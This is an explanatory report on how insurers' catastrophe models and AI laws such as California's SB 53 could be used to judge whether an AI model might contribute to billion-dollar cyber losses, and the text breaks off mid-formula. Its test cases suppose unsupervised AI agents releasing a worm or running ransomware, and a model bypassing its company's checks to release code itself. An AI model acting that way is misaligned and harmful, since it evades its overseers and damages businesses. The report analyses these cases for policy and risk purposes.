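# Estimating in advance whether an AI system could cause catastrophic cyber losses

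## What is being estimated, and why insurers come into it

Several AI laws and bills treat an AI model as a catastrophic risk if it could help cause damage above a fixed sum, such as one billion dollars in a single incident. A cyberattack is one way to cause that much damage, so before a developer releases a model, someone has to judge whether people could cause a loss that large by misusing it. That misuse has not happened yet, and few people outside the company may have used the model.

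Cyber losses are the costs, such as lost sales, repairs, ransoms and lawsuits, that follow when computer systems fail or an intruder gets into them. Most are small. AI affects these losses because models have become good at finding the software flaws that attackers use to get in. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements and the international body of insurance supervisors, describes models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that find these flaws on their own, faster and on a larger scale than human teams. Defenders can use the same ability to repair the flaws first, and the paper leaves open which side will gain more.

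Few people estimate rare and very large cyber losses for a living. Most of them work in insurance or sell services to insurers, so anyone who needs such an estimate for a legal purpose will probably draw on their work.

### Damage, capability and risk thresholds

A damage threshold is a sum of money or number of casualties above which a law or company policy treats a possible harm as catastrophic. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the threshold in the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, concerns models that could materially contribute, in one incident, to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

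A capability threshold is a level of measured model ability that triggers safeguards. For example, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards once a model can automate a whole cyber operation against "reasonably hardened targets", as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability of a given amount of harm. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives that example and sketches a cyber equivalent, in which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points. Some laws also set thresholds for compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Compute is only loosely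 linked to harm, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out the models that need a closer look.

Converting one kind of threshold into another is hard. Turning a score on a hacking test into a sum of money requires knowing how many people would misuse the model, how skilled and determined they are, how well their targets would defend themselves, and what each success would cost. A damage threshold sets the sum but not how probable the loss has to be. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind, yet in 2024 they advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk were "still highly unreliable". Companies have largely done so for cyber. That advice only partly helps developers subject to a law that names a sum of money, because they still have to argue that a model below the capability threshold could not contribute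 to a billion-dollar loss.

A judgement is ex ante if someone makes it before the harm occurs and ex post if they make it afterwards. A later analysis from the California Legislature explains that SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model (ex ante) and requires the state to set up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents (ex post). An investigator can work from invoices, server logs and insurance claims after an incident, but only simulations, comparisons with other events and expert opinion are available beforehand.

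### Economic loss, insured loss and damage to property

"A billion dollars of damage" can mean different things. In an invented example, malware wipes the computers of a building-supplies wholesaler, which cannot take orders for a week. It misses $10 million in sales but keeps the goods, which cost it $6 million, so it loses $4 million of income. It pays technicians $2 million to restore its data and spends $1 million replacing machines that no longer start. A builder waiting for a delivery has to pay an idle crew and loses another $1 million.

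The economic loss is the total financial cost to everyone affected, insured or not, which here is $8 million. The insured loss is the part that insurers pay after policy limits and exclusions. The wholesaler's own costs are $7 million, but its cyber policy is capped at $5 million and the builder has no cover, so the insured loss is $5 million. Property damage in the ordinary sense is $1 million for the ruined machines, or $3 million if a court also counts the wiped data as property.

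Now suppose the same attack hits many identical wholesalers. The total reaches a billion dollars at 125 wholesalers if we count economic loss, 200 if we count insured loss, and 1,000 if we count the cost of the dead machines.

Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. That fraction is rough, since estimates of the yearly total run from around $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion. A typical cyber policy covers the cost of responding to an incident, lost business income, data restoration, extortion and claims from third parties. Insurers generally exclude physical damage and leave it to property policies. Lost business income is the largest item, at 51% of costs in figures from the reinsurer Munich Re, and a definition confined to property might not include it.

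Even insured losses from a cyberattack do not always appear as claims on cyber policies. Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of the insured losses from the NotPetya malware, which spread through companies around the world in 2017, came through claims on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. A count of claims on cyber policies alone would have missed most of the insured losses. Insurers have since rewritten many property policies to specify whether cyberattacks are covered.

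### Four ways a cyber event becomes very large

Most cyber incidents stay inside one organisation. Losses reach the billions when a single cause produces a great many incidents, which insurers call accumulation, or when many other organisations depend on the victim. There are four main routes to losses on this scale.

Self-spreading malware is the most direct way to cause losses at many firms. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file or clicking a link, so the attacker need not choose each victim and may not be able to stop the worm once it is loose. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, compares malware with other causes of loss. A broken computer does a little harm to one firm. A dishonest employee can cripple a firm but rarely affects others. Worms and viruses do heavy damage to many firms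 at once.

An attacker can also reach many victims by breaking into a shared supplier, a company whose software or services many others have already let into their networks. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in a routine software update and gained access to thousands of organisations, including American government agencies. In July 2021 criminals used a flaw in a Kaseya tool, which IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers, to spread ransomware (malware that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) to as many as 2,000 businesses in 17 countries. An attack can pass through more than one supplier, as in 2023, when the phone software company 3CX passed malware on to its customers after an employee installed a financial app whose maker had been hacked.

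An outage at a cloud or software provider can happen without an attack. More than three quarters of companies use cloud services across most or all of their operations, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which account for over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, each had a significant outage in 2025, Currat and colleagues note. Businesses may be coming to depend on AI companies in the same way. The cyber risk modelling firm CyberCube warned of concentration among AI model providers as well as cloud providers, in an analysis reported by the trade publication Artemis.

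The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–14 November 2026 gives an idea of the sums involved. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected estimates of the insured loss from several industry observers. CyberCube thought it would most likely be under $100 million and put a cautious upper bound at $350 million, according to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*. These figures don't measure the outage's total cost to the economy. The insured loss depends heavily on policy terms. Many policies pay only once an outage has outlasted a waiting period, and some do not cover failures without a malicious cause, as Recamara (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*.

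The remaining route is an attack on physical infrastructure, such as a power grid, a water system or a factory. Computers control the equipment, so an intruder can break things as well as erase data. In 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described an attack on a steel mill. The attackers got into the mill's network through deceptive emails and took over its control systems, and a blast furnace then shut down in an uncontrolled way, with massive damage. When the target is a utility, the cost spreads to everyone who needs its power or water. This route fits a legal test of property damage better than the other three do, but cyber insurance reflects it least well, because insurers normally exclude both physical damage and losses from the failure of power, water or telecommunications.

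### Insurers, reinsurers and modellers

An insurer collects a premium from every client and pays the claims of the few who suffer a loss. This works well for house fires, because they are mostly unrelated and the yearly total across many thousands of homes is fairly steady. Accumulation, where one event can cause losses for many clients at once, makes the total less predictable. If ten thousand clients rely on one cloud provider, they can all claim in the same week, and signing up more clients like them makes the combined claims larger. The insurer must already hold the money to pay those claims, so it needs a rough estimate in advance of how bad a rare event could be.

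Reinsurers insure insurers by covering a share of their losses, or the losses above an agreed amount. They therefore take on the same accumulation of risk from many insurers in many countries.

Catastrophe modellers are specialist firms that supply both with estimates. A catastrophe model is a computer program that "simulates thousands of plausible catastrophic events", in the words of the California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Model Fact Sheet*, and works out what they would cost. Three major vendors sell such models for cyber risk, and their results for the same set of policies can differ.

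Property insurers learned the need for such estimates from Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, recall that many insurers had judged hurricane risk from past claims, and that until 1989 no disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion. Andrew cost them about $15.5 billion out of an economic loss of roughly $26.5 billion, and at least 11 insurers became insolvent, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Within hours of landfall, AIR's simulations had pointed to a loss of up to $13 billion. The estimate met general disbelief, but the industry soon adopted catastrophe models.

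Cyber insurers have adopted the method, but on a weaker basis, because attackers, unlike wind, adapt to defences. Pain stresses that even a small shift in the balance between hackers and defenders can change both the likelihood and the cost of an incident. Governments have nonetheless begun to take a similar approach. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved exercises that will simulate AI-driven attacks on banks, with scenarios much like those insurers have modelled for years, as Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.

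### What an estimate must do to support a legal threshold

Insurers estimate losses to set prices and decide how much capital to hold. An error costs them money, but they can correct it when policies come up for renewal. A regulator who blocks or allows a model based on a loss estimate needs that estimate to meet a higher standard, which has five conditions.

1. It measures the right loss. If a law counts damage to property from one incident, a figure for one insurer's yearly claims does not answer the question. Even the word "catastrophe" varies: the insurance specialists whom Tatar, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) convened for *Strategies and Solutions Against Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* found no universal definition, since each company sets its own according to how much risk it can bear.

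2. It rests on a usable record. Many victims never report an incident, and old incidents say little about new methods of attack. Insurers were also issuing new versions of their cyber cover every six months, according to the same panel, so claims from different years may not be comparable.

3. It handles events that hit many victims at once. An estimate that treats each firm's loss as independent can be accurate for ordinary years and far too low for the year that matters.

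4. It isolates the AI system's part. That takes a baseline, the expected cyber loss without the system in question, and an uplift, the increase over the baseline that the system causes. Attacks that would have succeeded anyway, or with a rival's model, belong in the baseline. Losses that defenders prevent by using the same system count against the uplift.

5. It is firm enough to decide on. Had a law drawn its line at $500 million of insured loss, the published estimates for the Microsoft outage would have fallen on both sides of it, days after the event and with no doubt that it had occurred.

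## What the damage thresholds in AI laws and company policies say

Estimating the right loss requires knowing which losses the law counts. Three American states have adopted nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and a bill in Congress copies most of it. The definition has five elements: an amount of money, the kind of loss that counts, whether losses from separate events are added together, the causal link to the AI model, and how likely the harm has to be. Other texts, including company policies, combine these elements differently.

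### The texts and their legal status

SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion of damaged or lost property in one incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

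- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, concerned "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* summarises as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Lawmakers have since repealed that version, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition almost word for word. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according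 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though Illinois gives large developers until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A month later, another member was pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

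Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law, in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) sets out the bill as it stood that March, before later amendments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states to adopt. It would impose strict liability, so victims could recover their losses without proving that the developer was careless.

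The definition of catastrophic risk in each of the three state laws determines what a developer has to assess, publish and report. None of the laws bans the release of a model because it poses such a risk. In California, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. If a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, California gives any frontier developer 15 days to report it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model to the public while an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm.

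| Text | Amount | Loss counted | Adding up | Link to the model | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, excluding lost equity value | Single incident | "Materially contribute"; a cyberattack must lack meaningful human oversight | "Foreseeable and material" |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than $1 billion | Same | Single incident | Same, but also covers non-public help with a "cyber weapon" | "Foreseeable and material" |
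| SB 1047 (March 2024) | At least $500 million | Damage | No single-incident limit | Harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model | Developer must "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | More than $1 billion | Damage to property | Any 12 months | Harm "caused by" a model | None, since liability follows the harm |

The dollar amounts differ by a factor of two at most. The other elements make more difference to whether a given event counts.

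### Property and lost income

The state laws all define property as "tangible or intangible property", which makes it more likely that the invented wholesaler's wiped data counts as well as its ruined machines. If the data does count, 334 such victims would be enough to pass a billion dollars, rather than about 1,000.

It is less clear whether lost income counts. A company that cannot take orders for a week loses money it expected to earn rather than something it already owned. A developer could argue from the drafting history that lost income is excluded. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 contains the phrase "damage to rights in money or property", and the enacted law omits the words about money, which a court might read as a deliberate narrowing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the amendments that narrowed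 the bill, but mentions only in general terms that lawmakers refined some definitions.

There are also arguments for counting lost income. The California Legislature instructed that SB 53 be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, and "loss of" intangible property is a broad phrase. Lawmakers also explicitly excluded falls in the value of equity but did not exclude lost income. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because shares are plainly intangible property and needed an explicit exclusion, whereas future sales may never have been property at all.

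Lost business income is the largest item in cyber insurance claims, so leaving it out could cut an estimate roughly in half. It is also unclear whether the thresholds count losses to the victim's customers and suppliers, such as the builder who paid an idle crew. An estimator can publish separate totals with and without lost income, because a single total would rest on a legal assumption that readers might not notice.

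### One incident or a year's total

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count only harm from "a single incident", but none of them defines an incident. They define a "critical safety incident", but that term only determines what developers must report. A worm that spreads from one machine to thousands of companies is easy to treat as one incident, but a string of break-ins by the same attacker, using the same flaw over several months, is harder to classify.

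The Future of Life Institute's model bill adds up property damage over any 12 months. It combines deaths across all the models that one developer makes or controls, but for property it refers only to damage "in the aggregate", so a court would have to decide whether damage from several of a developer's models counts together.

The model bill also covers "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" and sets no minimum financial loss for it. A blackout could therefore qualify without an estimate of its cost, but someone would still have to judge whether the disruption was significant.

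### Contribution and cause

Under the state laws, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. The model does not have to be the main cause, and the harm does not have to be impossible without it. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 was more explicit, requiring that the harm be "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to a covered model, meaning one above the bill's size threshold.

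This comparison is close to uplift but uses a different baseline. An uplift baseline would normally include attacks that a rival's model could have enabled, whereas SB 1047 would have compared the harm with a world in which the attacker had no covered model at all. SB 53 has a similar feature. It excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the broad category that includes today's chatbots. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. It might still argue that its own model made no material contribution because the attacker had an equally good alternative.

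As a result, an estimate of uplift can be close to zero without settling whether the legal test is met. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models. Withdrawing any one of them might not prevent a single attack, since attackers would switch to the other four. If each developer relied on that reasoning, none would have a catastrophic risk to report, even if the five models together had made a billion-dollar attack far more likely. It is unclear whether the legal wording allows this argument.

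The exclusion for public information also covers only what a model "outputs", so it fits a chatbot that explains a known technique better than an agent that breaks into a network itself.

### The missing probability

SB 53 puts no number on the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose a developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its new model will carry out, unsupervised, a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. One company might call that risk material because the harm is so large, while another might dismiss it as remote, and SB 53 gives no way to tell which is right. The definition also doesn't set a period over which to measure the risk. Over five years of use, the same yearly estimate becomes about 1 in 200.

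Other drafts have used different wording, also without a figure. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds like a lower bar than "material". Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, a developer could avoid extra safeguards only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. Even a small chance might have prevented a developer from doing so, depending on how much doubt was reasonable.

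In practice, the developer chooses the number. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and requires only that they explain whether and how they assess these risks. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer with a defensible method therefore has considerable protection even if its estimate is badly wrong.

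California has no obvious way to fill the gap. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for company frameworks and would have licensed assessors consider probability alongside a model's benefits, but it also gives no figure for probability. The same official could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, partly to allow for inflation, but not its billion-dollar damage threshold, which would become easier to reach as prices rise.

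### Company policies and the EU code

SB 53 requires large developers to define "thresholds" for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law sets a damage threshold and leaves developers to turn it into capability thresholds. Most had already begun to write capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares 12 companies' policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them.

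OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework bases its capability thresholds on a damage threshold. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and sets capability thresholds at the point where a model would meaningfully increase the risk of such harm. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model opens a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

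OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least 200 times as large as SB 53's and, unlike SB 53's, clearly includes lost income because it counts economic damage. A $20 billion cyberattack could be catastrophic under California law and still fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's capability thresholds might still trigger safeguards against such an attack, because a model able to cause the larger loss could also cause the smaller one. But a developer that looked only for harm on OpenAI's scale would not have assessed the risk that SB 53 describes.

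xAI's August 2025 framework is closer to the state laws in size. It refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Ordinary commercial losses from a worm would not obviously qualify.

Most of the passages METR collected don't give a sum of money. Microsoft uses qualitative capability levels, which it considers more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes closer to a loss estimate. A model meets it if it gives attackers enough help to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. To apply that literally, an assessor would need to estimate both the probability and the size of the harm.

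The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also relies on capabilities. In the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk by what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. They may also add estimates of risk. Companies can meet this requirement without naming a sum of money, so they don't have to forecast losses, but the code also doesn't require them to use insurers' figures in the decision.

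### Four test cases

Four hypothetical events show how much the wording of a threshold matters. Each causes a $1.5 billion loss, which exceeds every dollar threshold in the laws and bills above if the whole loss counts.

- **The worm.** An AI agent that nobody is supervising releases a worm, which disrupts thousands of companies for a week. They lose $1.1 billion of income from missed sales, spend $300 million restoring data and pay $100 million to replace dead machines.
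- **The ransomware campaign.** Over one year, an unsupervised agent carries out 5,000 ransomware attacks. Each costs the victim $300,000, of which $220,000 is the ransom.
- **The faulty update.** A model writes an update for a popular security program. The company checks and releases it, and a mistake in the code corrupts customers' data, which costs $1.5 billion to restore. Nobody intended any harm.
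- **The assisted hackers.** A criminal gang uses a model to find software flaws and write malware. The gang chooses the targets and runs the attack, which destroys $1.5 billion of computers and data at power companies.

The table gives the most likely reading of each text, assuming that the developer could have foreseen the event and that the risk was material.

| Case | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Model bill | SB 1047 (March 2024) |
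|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Only if lost income counts | Only if lost income counts | Only if lost income counts, or if it disrupts critical infrastructure | Probably |
| Ransomware campaign | Only if it is a single incident | Only if it is a single incident | Probably, if a ransom is "damage to property" | Probably |
| Faulty update | No | No | Yes, if data is property | Doubtful |
| Assisted hackers | No | Perhaps, as help with a "cyber weapon" | Probably | Yes, if the attack was much harder without a model |

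The worm meets every condition of the state laws except possibly the amount, because the total is only $400 million if lost income doesn't count. SB 1047 referred to "damage", which covers lost income more naturally, but if a court had excluded lost income, the total would have fallen short of the bill's $500 million threshold.

The ransomware campaign clearly meets the dollar threshold in the state laws, since the ransoms alone come to $1.1 billion and money handed to a criminal is a loss of property. It is less clear whether 5,000 attacks count as one incident. A developer could point to separate victims, dates and ransom notes, and a regulator could reply that one agent carried out the whole campaign for one purpose. The regulator's argument would be stronger if the agent had exploited a single shared supplier over one weekend, as the criminals behind the Kaseya attack did in 2021. The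 model bill avoids this problem by using a yearly total, but it refers to "damage to property" without adding "or loss of", and stolen money is lost rather than damaged.

The state laws do not cover the faulty update, however much it costs. It is none of the listed crimes, and it is not a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, although none of the texts defines that term. The laws might apply if the model had bypassed the company's checks and released the update itself, because that could count as evading its user's control. The model bill does not require an attack, because it makes the developer liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes by accident. SB 1047 could have covered the update only through its general category of "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security".

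Insurers' scenarios for a very large cyber loss include outages at cloud and software providers that no attacker caused. A developer that borrows insurers' figures would have to remove those outages before comparing its estimate with SB 53's cyber provision.

The largest gap is in the case of the assisted hackers. People directed the attack throughout, so it does not meet the state laws' condition of "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Yet METR describes the cyberoffence threat that most company policies address as models helping malicious actors automate or enhance attacks. A developer could conclude that its model would make billion-dollar attacks by criminals much more likely and still have no catastrophic risk to report under SB 53.

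The definition depends heavily on the word "meaningful". Supervision could range from a gang approving every step to a criminal typing one instruction, leaving an agent running for a month and collecting the money. The criminal's agent probably has no meaningful supervision, but the definition gives no test for arrangements in between, such as a gang that chooses the victims and leaves everything else to the agent. An estimator would therefore have to forecast how attackers will divide the work with their tools as well as how much damage they will do.

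The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by covering models that provide help "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a cyber weapon, even if people remain in charge. But the bill does not define a cyber weapon, which might mean any destructive malware or only something built for use by a state. "Not publicly available" is also ambiguous. If the hackers used a model that anyone can subscribe to, its developer could argue that the help was publicly available, and on that reading the provision would cover little beyond models with restricted access. It is more natural to compare the model's help with what people could find elsewhere, but then the developer has to show what attackers could have done without the model.

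Under the model bill, the developer would probably be liable if a court accepted that the AI model was a cause of the harm. One of the bill's stated purposes is to give victims a remedy without having to prove "absence of human control". Liability comes only after the harm, but a company that wants to know in advance whether the bill covers it has to estimate whether its model could cause a billion dollars of damage, because the bill applies only to models with capabilities "sufficient" to cause harm on that scale.

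## How a cyber catastrophe model produces a loss figure

A billion-dollar threshold needs a probability to go with it, which the laws don't specify. Insurers need both numbers and get them from catastrophe models. The cyber versions copy the structure of hurricane and earthquake models. Guidewire, a software company that sells one of the three main cyber models, called a mass data breach the "technological equivalent of extreme weather" and divided up the calculation in the same way (Guidewire, 2019).

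Modellers produce a loss figure in five steps. They list possible events with a frequency for each, work out which firms each event would reach, estimate the damage to each of those firms, apply the terms of their insurance policies, and then simulate thousands of years of events. A hypothetical worm that spreads through a flaw in a popular accounting program can illustrate the first four steps.

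### The catalogue of events

Every event in the catalogue has a yearly frequency. The worm's is 2%, which means that such an event happens once in 50 years on average.

Most entries in a model's catalogue of events start from a single point of failure, a product or provider that many firms depend on, such as an operating system, an email service or a cloud company. Modellers then add an attacker and a method. The modelling firm CyberCube builds each attack scenario around one of eight classes of attacker. *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), a study of the American market by CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, used 23 classes of scenario. In one, a disgruntled employee releases malware inside a cloud company, and in another, criminals encrypt everything that a cloud storage company holds. Each class can apply to several providers, so catalogues grow quickly. Moody's, another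 of the main vendors, lists more than 20,000 distinct events, according to The Insurer's *Cyber*.

Pain explains that some vendors estimate frequencies by describing future attacks with a standard statistical distribution, while others break an attack into stages and judge how often attackers would get through each one. For the worm, suppose that capable groups try to build one twice a year, that one attempt in ten produces working code, and that one working worm in ten spreads before anyone stops it. Multiplying the three gives 2% a year. Nobody has observed any of those numbers directly, and doubling any one of them doubles the result.

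Users can also adjust the frequencies. In 2019, CyberCube's software had low, default and high settings. The low setting was for quieter attackers or better-defended targets, and the high setting was for extreme stress. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube chose the default because it was closest to industry practice.

### The footprint

An event's footprint is the set of firms it reaches. Suppose 100,000 firms use the accounting program. Half have installed a repair for the flaw before the worm arrives, and other defences stop it at 60% of the rest, so it disables 20,000 firms. If only 30% had installed the repair, the worm would have disabled 28,000.

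Modellers therefore need to know which firms use which technology, and how quickly they patch it. CyberCube's software maps dependencies on more than 1,000 products and services. When modellers don't know what technology a firm uses, they can estimate it from market shares, as Moody's does by industry, revenue and country. Moody's also varies the number of vulnerable firms according to how fast they install patches.

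The model also needs a list of the firms an event could affect. No one has a full list of the world's cyber policies, so modellers build a synthetic portfolio, an invented set of policyholders that resembles the market. Guy Carpenter started with about 6,000 real policies, roughly a tenth of the American market by premium, and added 49,000 more in the same proportions of small and large firms. Coalition, an insurer that scans its own clients' systems, argues in *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk* that location, industry and revenue are poor proxies for the technology a firm uses. For example, two portfolios with the same mix of retailers and banks can depend on different email providers.

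### The damage to each firm

Of the 20,000 firms the worm disables, 19,000 are small and lose $50,000 each, and 1,000 are large and lose $1.05 million each. The small firms lose $950 million in total and the large ones $1.05 billion, so the economic loss is $2 billion.

A modeller can estimate a single firm's lost income by multiplying its daily revenue, the share of sales it loses, its profit margin on those sales and the number of days it is offline. A firm with $100,000 of sales a day that loses 60% of them for five days, at a 40% margin, loses $120,000. Investigation, recovery and legal costs are added to this. *Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) presents a model of this kind built jointly by the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re. The model also counts firms that detect the intruder before it disables them but still have to pay for an investigation, and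 firms that lose sales because a supplier is down.

The mix of costs depends heavily on the event. In Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's scenario of a long cloud outage, lost business income made up 92% of the insured loss. In their scenario of data theft from a large email provider, it made up only about 9%, and the main costs were investigation (65%) and legal liability (25%). The costliest scenario, mass data loss through a flaw in an operating system, caused an insured loss of $23.8 billion. Data restoration accounted for about 2% of that, or less than half a billion dollars. If a court counted only the cost of restoring data as damage to property, the insured losses that qualify might not pass a billion-dollar threshold even in this scenario.

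### From economic loss to insured loss

In the fourth step, the model applies the terms of each policy. Suppose a quarter of the small firms and 60% of the large ones have cyber insurance. The small firms bear the first $10,000 of any loss themselves, so each of the 4,750 insured ones receives $40,000. The large firms bear the first $250,000, and each of the 600 insured ones receives $800,000. Insurers pay $190 million to the small firms and $480 million to the large ones, a total of $670 million for an event that cost the economy $2 billion.

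Modellers have to calculate insurance payments firm by firm, because using the average loss can give the wrong total. If half of the large firms had lost $100,000 each and the other half $2 million each, the average would still be $1.05 million. But the first half would get nothing and the second half $1.75 million each, so insurers would pay the large firms $525 million instead of $480 million. Georgiou's model allows for this variation by drawing losses from a lognormal distribution, in which most losses are modest and a few are very large.

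Small differences in policy wording, such as the length of the waiting period, also affect the insured loss. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube assumed a waiting period of eight hours where a policy gave none. According to the trade publication Insurance Insider US, CyberCube found that the strictest clauses on widespread events could remove up to 65% of a very large insured loss, though the attack's cost to the economy would be the same.

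A legal damage threshold applies to the loss before this step, which modellers call the ground-up loss. Vendors calculate it, but their figure may be too low because the portfolio often contains only insured firms. In the worm example, the ground-up loss of the 5,350 insured firms is about $870 million. This leaves out the other 14,650 victims, whose losses bring the total above $1 billion.

### Simulating ten thousand years

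The computer now draws events from the catalogue at random for each of many simulated years, commonly 10,000. Each is a possible version of the same coming year, as Latchman explains for hurricanes in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes*. Most contain no catastrophe. Simulated year 2882 in Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's study contained two, a mass data loss through Windows 7 and a ransomware attack on the file-storage company Dropbox.

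The two firms drew the number of events in each year from a Poisson distribution, which treats events as independent and gives them a steady average rate. CyberCube's software also offered a negative binomial distribution, which allows events to cluster in bad years. That may be more realistic if one leaked hacking tool leads to several attacks.

The simulation ends with a list of yearly losses, and three measures come from it.

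The average annual loss is the mean over all simulated years:

average annual loss = sum of all yearly losses ÷ number of years

The exceedance probability is the share of years in which losses go above a stated amount:

exceedance probability of x = number of years with losses above x ÷ number of years

The 1-in-200-year loss is the smallest amount with at most a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a given year. In a run of 10,000 simulated years, it is roughly the 50th-largest yearly loss. Despite the name, a loss this large can happen next year, or twice in a decade.

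Modellers calculate exceedance probabilities in two ways. The aggregate method uses the total of a year's losses, and the occurrence method uses only the year's largest event. The difference is large in Guidewire and Guy Carpenter's *2025 US Cyber Industry Exposure Database and Loss Curve* (2025). In its 1-in-100-year result, American cyber insurers pay out 174% of the premiums they collect, with 69 points from ordinary claims and 105 from a single $9.9 billion catastrophe. The year's total works out to about $16 billion, but a law that counts losses from a single incident would include only the $9.9 billion.

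### Three events and a billion-dollar threshold

A catalogue of three invented events is small enough to work out by hand. The losses are economic, and the first event is the worm.

| Event | Yearly frequency | Loss | Frequency × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm in an accounting program | 2% | $2 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Ransomware at a large cloud provider | 0.5% | $12 billion | $0.06 billion |
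| Destructive worm in an operating system | 0.1% | $60 billion | $0.06 billion |

With a catalogue this short, the average annual loss does not require a simulation. It is the sum of the last column:

average annual loss = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + f₃L₃ = $0.16 billion

Here f is an event's yearly frequency and L its loss. For the occurrence exceedance probability, let F(x) be the combined frequency of all events that cost more than x. If events follow a Poisson distribution, then:

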